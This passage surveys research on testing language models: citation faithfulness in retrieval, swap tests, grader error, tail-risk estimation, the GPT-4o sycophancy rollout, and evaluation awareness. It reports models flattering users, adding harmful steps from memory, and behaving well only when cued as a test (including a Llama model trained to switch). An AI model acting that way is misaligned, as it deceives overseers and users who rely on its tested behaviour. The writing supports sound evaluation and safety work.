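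The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the model essentially never cited these passages for the claim. This comparison mattered more for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these in 79% to 90% of answers after the planting, down from 100% before it.

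Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. But the agents did not run their own searches, so the experiment may have missed an effect that appears only when they do.

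The planting test shows that a citation can follow matching words instead of the source of the answer, but its implications for ordinary citations are less clear. After the edit, the passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it could just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check how many cases it fits. The model may also have taken the answer from the right passage and only attached the wrong citation number.

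Evidence on newer commercial models is thinner. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) evaluated answers to scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest for relevance (0.756) but only 0.417 for citation faithfulness, compared with 0.758 for a system that declined to answer when the passages were inadequate. The research team concluded that leading models had answered mostly from what they learned in training. This is plausible, but the metric measures whether the cited text supports the answer, so a low score could also mean that the model misread the passages. A high score wouldn't have shown that the passages caused the answers, either.

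### The swap test

A more direct approach is to change the fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes. The insurer could replace 5,000 with 6,000 in every retrieved passage and ask the question again. If the assistant answers 6,000, the passage determined the figure. If it still answers 5,000, the figure came from somewhere else, most likely from memory.

This is an external method, so it works even when a developer keeps the weights secret. It still reveals a cause, though readers of the general case against external methods might think that impossible.

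Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the test on six open models with 800 factual questions each. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it with a false one. These are the shares of answers that kept the original value:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
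| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.8 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 15.7% |

As in the other experiments, the large majority of answers followed the passages. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, presumably because they have memorized more, but the Llama model did so about twice as often as a Qwen model of similar size. The trend with size may not hold for today's largest models, which are far bigger than any of these.

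The answers from memory had citations about as often as the others, and in the four larger models between 89% and 100% of them had one. Abbas and colleagues then tried an automatic checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim. For all six models, it separated the two kinds of answer no better than chance. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation works for ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would approve such a citation, but it doesn't fit the test. The swap had removed the original value from the passages, so the cited text contradicted the answer and a careful checker should have noticed. The result is therefore better evidence of a weakness in this checker than of a limit on checking in general.

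Swap tests are easy to get wrong. In their first attempt, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the researchers counted that answer as memory. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the measured rates.

The size of the change also matters. The 7.6-billion-weight Qwen model kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the new year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may well use a passage normally and reject it only when the content looks absurd. The wording of the edit could matter too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, and notes that clumsy substitutions make a passage seem implausible.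 So the share of answers a model gives from memory can change with the passage it is given.

In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the edited figure from the passage, added the one it had learned, and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the passage. An operator might welcome this behaviour, since a misprint in the manual could otherwise cost a lot of money. But a model can react to the test itself, so a suspicious-looking edit may not show how it treats a genuine update.

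The test's design imposes other limits. The test needs an answer with a value that someone can swap. About 70% of the short factual answers had one, but only 17% to 22% of the answers on two other question sets did. In 19% to 24% of the cases, the test was inconclusive because the new answer contained neither the original value nor the replacement. Each result also applies to only one value in one answer. If the insurer's assistant switches from 5,000 to 6,000 after the swap, the manual supplied the limit, but the decision to pay may still depend on the postcode. Even a hundred successful swaps do not establish what the model will do with the next passage, although a random sample would allow an estimate.

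### Can internal signals show that a model ignored its documents?

Running every question twice takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a signal that can identify answers from memory in a single run. They usually report how well the signal works as an AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

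Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to detect answers that came from the model's memory instead of the documents. The best ones used the model's output probabilities at the disputed number, with and without the documents, and averaged an AUC of about 0.79. They don't require access to activations, but many commercial models don't reveal output probabilities either. The signal mostly indicated whether the model already knew the fact. The 7.6-billion-weight Qwen model answered from memory for 13.2% of the facts it already knew, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But it followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 facts it knew, so a detector that flagged all known facts would mostly raise false alarms. At best, 45% of the flags in the experiment were correct.

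This pattern also makes the masking worse than in the insurance table, which assumed that the model ignores passages at random. If it ignores them mainly when it already has an answer, its failures will cluster where its memory was correct until recently, and it will be most likely to miss a change to a well-known rule.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, went further inside. They computed two scores from the activations of small Llama models. One, E, measures how closely the generated text matches the parts of the documents that the model's attention mechanism picked out. The other, P, measures how much the layers thought to store knowledge change the prediction of the next token. The detector combines them:

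risk of an unsupported answer = a × P − b × E

The coefficients a and b are positive, so the risk rises as stored knowledge contributes more and the documents contribute less. Disturbing the components behind these scores worsened the models' predictions more than disturbing other components did, which suggests that these components play a causal role. The model sometimes overlooked the relevant text, but more often it identified the text and then failed to carry the information through to its output.

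As a detector, this was only somewhat better than grading from outside. On Llama-2-7B it reached an AUC of 0.746 on one dataset, compared with 0.729 for the best external grader, and 0.795 compared with 0.711 on a second. Both datasets label answers that the documents contradict or don't support, which a patient reader could find by comparing the texts. The test did not include the harder case, where the model answers from memory and the documents happen to support the answer.

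Correcting the behaviour by adjusting the model's internal components is also difficult. *Memory vs. Context?* describes earlier work that found some components promoting the passage's answer and others promoting the memorised one. It also describes later work by Li and colleagues, in which the same components switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two answers changed slightly. Adjusting a single component may therefore not reliably push the model towards the documents.

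### Documents can also change a model's safety

Documents can affect whether a model answers at all. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to their eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The documents markedly changed the behaviour of eight models, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Harmful passages were not the main reason, since the rate was still 7.9% when two other models judging the passages did not agree that any was unsafe. Under the same condition, the rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

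In some cases the models put harmless information to harmful use. One model turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases the models added harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't fully carry over to summarising sources.

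A newer experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), suggests that this problem depends on the model. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models were most harmful when the documents included the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of the questions without documents and to 41.3% with documents that included the answer.

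When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models returned to roughly their original rate of harmful responses or below it, a fourth was slightly above, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly worse. It refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it replied that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied its own steps. Random documents made all the models safer, partly because the models replied that the information wasn't there. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that this is different from being unwilling to help, and it would disappear as soon as the right document was retrieved.

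The two experiments used different questions, models and safety graders, so the newer one doesn't refute the older. In both, a model's safety without documents was an unreliable guide to its safety with them. In the newer test, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with documents on the topic.

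## How much can graded outputs show about how often a model fails?

An operator who can't fully control a model through its prompt or documents can still grade its outputs to measure how often it fails. Some models behave differently when they are being tested, but even for a model that doesn't, a perfect score is weak evidence about rare failures.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random. The chance that the model gets them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

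(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of test runs of n outputs would have no failures.

After 200 correct recommendations, the insurer can therefore conclude that its assistant's failure rate is below 1.5%, provided the test claims were a random sample of the claims it will receive. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit falls to 0.1%. At that limit, a service with a million uses a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

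The true rate may be far below the limit. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turned the calculation around and asked how often a flawed model would pass. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest test set in the paper has 2,100. These are the chances of a clean run:

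| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur, who works for a security firm, thinks critics go too far when they dismiss safety benchmarks. A clean run on AdvBench is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would nearly always pass.

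These figures assume that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will tend to handle the others. A standard correction is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts give as much information as about 880 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

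Testers also have to decide what to count. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which listed harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers cannot calculate from the report what share of responses were harmful, which is what matters to users. The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), 6.1% of the outputs from one model, GPT-OSS, were gibberish, which counts as failure under only one of the paper's three definitions.

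### Lessons from life-critical software

Engineers had this problem before language models existed. Two papers from 1993 examined software for uses such as flight control, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years to see one fail.

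Language models are easier to test in one respect, since an operator can generate three million short outputs fairly quickly, but grading them is harder. Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per output, one person would need 50,000 hours to grade all three million, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rare ones remain. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

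They also worked out what an observer with no other information should expect from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing:

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some number of hours without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. If we count outputs instead of hours, a model with 3,000 failure-free outputs has a 50% chance of producing another 3,000, and about a 0.3% chance of producing another million, before it fails.

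Much greater confidence than this requires strong evidence from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources, including the developer's record, mathematical proofs and knowledge of how the program's parts fit together, and found none strong enough for the most demanding requirements. If a developer's last ten products all met the standard, similar reasoning gives the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. Some engineers had hoped to reach extreme reliability by having several separately written programs vote on each answer, but such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. These arguments show that people can know a system's structure in detail and still be unable to demonstrate that it is reliable enough, though they concern ordinary software and don't settle what interpretability can achieve.

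Most uses of language models don't need the reliability of a flight control system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons make mistakes too. If the insurer's staff get 3% of claims wrong, an upper limit of 1.5% on the model's error rate may be good enough.

Testers can also learn more from each trial by actively searching for failures. Kaur considers a search that provokes a failure in 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable improve ninefold. Testers using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without a failure to get the same improvement when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. However, the tester has to know that the search works 90% of the time, which means trying it on a model known to have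 the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed.

### When the grader is wrong

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that a model fails on 1% of inputs, and the grader catches 80% of the failures but also flags 5% of the good outputs. In 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
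|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 5.75% of the outputs, almost six times the true failure rate, and only about 14% of the flagged outputs are real failures. A person who reviewed every flagged output could remove the false alarms but would not see the 20 failures the grader missed.

If the grader's two error rates are known, a formula recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both error rates from outputs that people have also graded. Their formula, rewritten for failures, is:

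true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct answer. But when failures are rare, the result is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the operator puts that rate at 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 0.3%, and at 4.5% it rises to 1.7%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 good outputs graded by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 hand-graded answers gave an interval ten percentage points wide, which would be narrow enough to distinguish a mediocre model from a good one but too wide to measure a failure rate of 1%.

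A larger test set doesn't remove a grader's bias, because the same bias affects every case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left over after correction can make the worse one score higher.

Language models used as graders have several biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five graders preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, though all five usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that graders that handle images as well as text also tended to prefer wordier answers with the same meaning, and gave their own answers higher marks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found biases in both directions when a label attributed the answer to the grader itself or to another model.

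These biases distort comparisons between models, but for safety tests, missed failures are a bigger concern. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of a model's outputs could raise the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. If the grader in the table got worse by that much, it would miss 44 failures instead of 20. The share of outputs it flagged would fall only from 5.75% to 5.51%, and an operator watching that figure would probably not notice the change.

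Giving a grader the operator's own rules may not help much either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The graders could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. A grader could similarly misjudge answers about an insurance policy with an unusual exclusion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are better at identifying violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study had no correct labels, so it measured the consistency of the graders' verdicts rather than their accuracy.

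*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four specialised safety graders with people's labels on outputs from models under attack, and the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. But the test was harder than ordinary grading, because the researchers labelled only outputs that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The four graders are also old by now. Newer ones may do better, but the operator would have to check this against human labels on outputs from its own system.

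### When real use differs from the test set

A model's overall failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of input of (share of inputs × failure rate for that kind)

The insurer's test set had no southern claims with proof of loss. Suppose such claims make up one in ten after launch. The assistant got its test answers right by relying on postcodes, so it refuses all of these claims and gets at least 10% of all claims wrong. The 1.5% limit on its failure rate, calculated with the rule of three, applies only to claims like the 200 in the test.

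The same applies to ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini observed that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another safety benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of word overlap, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real requests. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same result. A failure rate on these benchmarks is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use. This isn't necessarily a fault in the benchmarks, since their designers wanted to imitate attackers and the real requests were mostly ordinary. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

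Rewording a request can change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test, and estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". The second wording was the worst of the 25 rewrites, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical change, but a tester who had tried only the first would have thought the model safe.

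Kaur describes this kind of problem as a gap between refusing particular wordings and avoiding the harm itself. A model that has learned only to refuse particular wordings can pass a test and then fail when someone puts the request in the past tense or in another language. Angell and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they measured only how often the model gave harmful answers, not what made it refuse. Testing several versions of each request helps whether or not this explanation is right.

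### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared one answer per prompt with the majority verdict on 20 and found that the single answer gave the wrong classification for about 7.5% of prompts. Angell and colleagues went much further and sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. They compared these with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

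| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader error could explain part of this increase. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in a batch of 10,000 harmless ones 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues used the grader StrongREJECT. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked StrongREJECT's flags, people judged a substantial share of the flagged outputs to be harmless. The paper also warns that attacks which generate many outputs tend to exploit false alarms. The right-hand column may therefore be too high, though testing only a single answer clearly misses some of the risk.

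Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a statistical method called importance sampling. They used activation steering to make a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference:

estimated risk = average of [(1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model / probability under the steered model)]

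Suppose 50 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the steered model as under the original. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the weights, so it is an internal method that reduces the number of samples an external test needs. It doesn't explain why the model gives a harmful answer.

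In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to predict how likely the worst of many thousands of prompts is to produce an unwanted behaviour, using a test on only a few hundred. They estimated this probability for each test prompt and extrapolated from the ten highest. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. At 10,000 prompts it should shrink by another third, to about −2.7, a probability of 0.2%. At 100,000 prompts the forecast is 1.7%.

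The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, checked this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

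To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment with freely generated answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. But in cases where the test had not yet triggered the behaviour, which is when an operator would most need a forecast, the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

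These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test contained. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 prompts to the billions of requests that large services receive would require extrapolating much further. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

### The GPT-4o update

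In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's checks failed to catch this sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. The episode is a well-known recent failure of output testing, but it had little to do with rare events.

OpenAI tested the update on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and ran safety tests that concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The results on the question sets generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and had not asked its expert testers to look for it. The testers sensed that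 something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user reactions.

The rollout finished on 25 April. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of someone who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It first changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old version of the model the next day.

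In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it added that the update had introduced a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this probably weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with real users also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching sycophancy in a model trained to earn users' approval.

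Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression. Other changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before general release.

A better external test would probably have caught the problem. The behaviour was common enough to become obvious within two days, so a few hundred well-chosen prompts should have been enough. A simple test is to ask the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and see whether the model agrees both times. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so testers would not have needed hindsight to try this. Its experts had also warned the company, which chose to release the update anyway, so more test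 data might not have prevented that mistake.

Problems that nobody has thought to test for are harder to catch. OpenAI accepts that its tests won't catch everything. Goodfire argues that tools for comparing the old and new models' internals could help by showing what had changed, even when nobody knows what to look for, but it doesn't demonstrate that this would have worked on GPT-4o. Developers could also compare the models' outputs by giving both models thousands of ordinary conversations and having people describe how the answers differ.

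## Can tests tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when tested?

The calculations for graded outputs assume that a model treats a test case as it would a real one. This assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is, or may be, under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This needn't involve anything like suspicion, since the model may simply have learned to associate certain prompt layouts with certain kinds of answer. But if it answers differently when it detects a test, a larger test set gives a more precise measurement of its behaviour under test without showing how it behaves in real use.

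### Two models with the same test results

Suppose an operator is weighing two hypotheses about a model. Under A, it behaves well everywhere, and under B, it behaves well only in tests. Bayes' rule determines how test data D should change the odds:

odds of A against B after the test = odds before the test × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the data are four times as probable under A as under B, the odds of A quadruple. If both hypotheses make the data equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. In that case, someone who gave B one chance in 50 before the test should still give it one chance in 50 afterwards, however many good results the test produces.

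Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that this happens under three assumptions. (Other versions of the paper have different titles and model details.)

- The test covers a finite set of possible exchanges with the model.
- A model's behaviour can depend on a signal that tends to accompany tests, such as the phrasing of the system prompt.
- Two possible models behave identically in every exchange that the test covers, but differently somewhere else.

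The probability of a test exchange depends on how likely the tester is to send each message, how likely the model is to give each reply, and which signals the model picks up. Under the assumptions, all of these are the same for A and B. Any set of test results is therefore as likely with A as with B, so no way of judging the results can identify the model better than guessing.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which doesn't require awareness of being tested. The insurer's documents rule and postcode rule satisfy it too, because they agreed on all 200 test claims. Awareness makes the problem harder to fix. The insurer could separate its two rules by testing a random sample of new claims, since southern claims with proof of loss would eventually turn up. But new claims don't help if a model reacts to signs of the test itself, because claims in the same test set-up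 carry the same signs.

Santos-Grueiro illustrated this with a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always surrounded the bridge. One agent avoided the lava whether or not it saw guardrails. The other took the safe path when it saw plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut when it didn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 9 times and the second 8 times. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

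A second demonstration used a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Santos-Grueiro trained it to respond to the same requests with the label "REFUSE" when the system prompt signalled an evaluation and "COMPLY" when it signalled real use. On new requests, the model chose the right label every time. Anyone who saw only its outputs from evaluation mode would have thought it was cautious. The training ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so it is not hard to make a model that switches its behaviour on a cue.

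The switch broke, however, when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning. The model then gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained neither label. Of the 960 that contained one, 959 were "REFUSE", including 501 where the prompt was meant to signal real use. The model had evidently learned particular phrases rather than the idea of a test. Rewording the prompts would not have brought out the hidden "COMPLY" behaviour, but a tester would have seen from the malformed outputs that something was wrong. A model that recognised tests by their meaning would be harder to catch.

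### A model that recognises nine tests out of ten

Real models are unlikely to produce exactly the same test results as a perfectly behaved one. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, but otherwise fails 10% of the time:

failure rate in tests = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate there is 10%. The tester sees 1%, which is also what a model that fails once in 100 everywhere would produce. The discrepancy grows as the model gets better at recognising tests:

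| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in real use | Expected failures in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 300 |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 30 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.3 |

In the last row, a run of 3,000 tests has about a 74% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. That limit is correct for tests but a hundred times too low for real use.

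The 30 failures in the second row still rule out a model that never fails. It also helps to look at which tests the model failed, because failures concentrated in the most realistic ones would suggest that the model had recognised the others as tests.

Santos-Grueiro also derived a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ:

gap ≤ √(2 × I)

The gap is the difference in the probability of any given behaviour, such as a failure, between test and non-test conditions. I is the mutual information between the model's input and whether the model is in a test, calculated with natural logarithms. It measures how much the input reveals about whether the model is being tested. If the input reveals nothing, I is zero and there can be no gap.

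If a model's only clue to whether it is being tested is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55% of the time, and tests are as common as real use, then I is about 0.005 and the gap can be at most ten percentage points. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to 86 points, which rules out very little. To guarantee a gap below one point, the signal must be right no more than 50.5% of the time. Tests therefore have to resemble real use very closely for this formula to guarantee a small gap, although a model won't necessarily act on every clue it has.

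### What the argument leaves open

The result applies only to tests that differ from real use in some way the model can detect. It shows that a model could pass such tests and then behave worse in real use, but experiments are needed to find out how many models do. Hypothesis B might be very unlikely to begin with, and if so, it remains very unlikely. Santos-Grueiro points out that tests are still useful because they detect every model that misbehaves during testing.

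Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying a model's good behaviour would require evidence beyond inputs and outputs, but the proof doesn't show that such evidence would be enough. An auditor who records activations during a test also has finite data, and if two models produce the same recordings, the likelihood ratio between them is again 1.

The weights are a more promising source of evidence. If two models run on the same software but respond differently to some input, their weights must differ, so the weights always contain the information needed to tell the models apart. But an auditor normally has only one model to examine, and would need to work out what its billions of weights imply for inputs that nobody has tried. Santos-Grueiro accepts that linking internal features to reliably good behaviour is an unsolved problem.

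### How often models recognise tests

Recent figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The highest comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure doesn't show whether the model believed it was being tested or whether it then acted differently.

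*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic reviews transcripts from its automated audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readouts connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Anthropic's figures for the share of transcripts that scored this high are 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

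This standard is stricter than AISI's because the recognition has to be linked to a choice, but it depends on the readouts being right. The two tests also used different situations, so subtracting 43 from 96 doesn't show that awareness made no difference in the remaining 53% of cases.

In December 2026, OpenAI said more generally that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

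Even for a single model, the way a tester measures awareness can change the result. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's comparison of two earlier Claude models:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

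Counting only spontaneous mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. Asking the model afterwards also has a weakness, because the question introduces the idea of a test. The answer shows that the model can identify a test, but not whether it did so during the task.

### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

Internal methods might detect a model's awareness of being tested even when the model never mentions it. To check whether they do, researchers need to know when the model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this need with a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known property so they can try detection methods on it.

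They started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and trained it in two stages:

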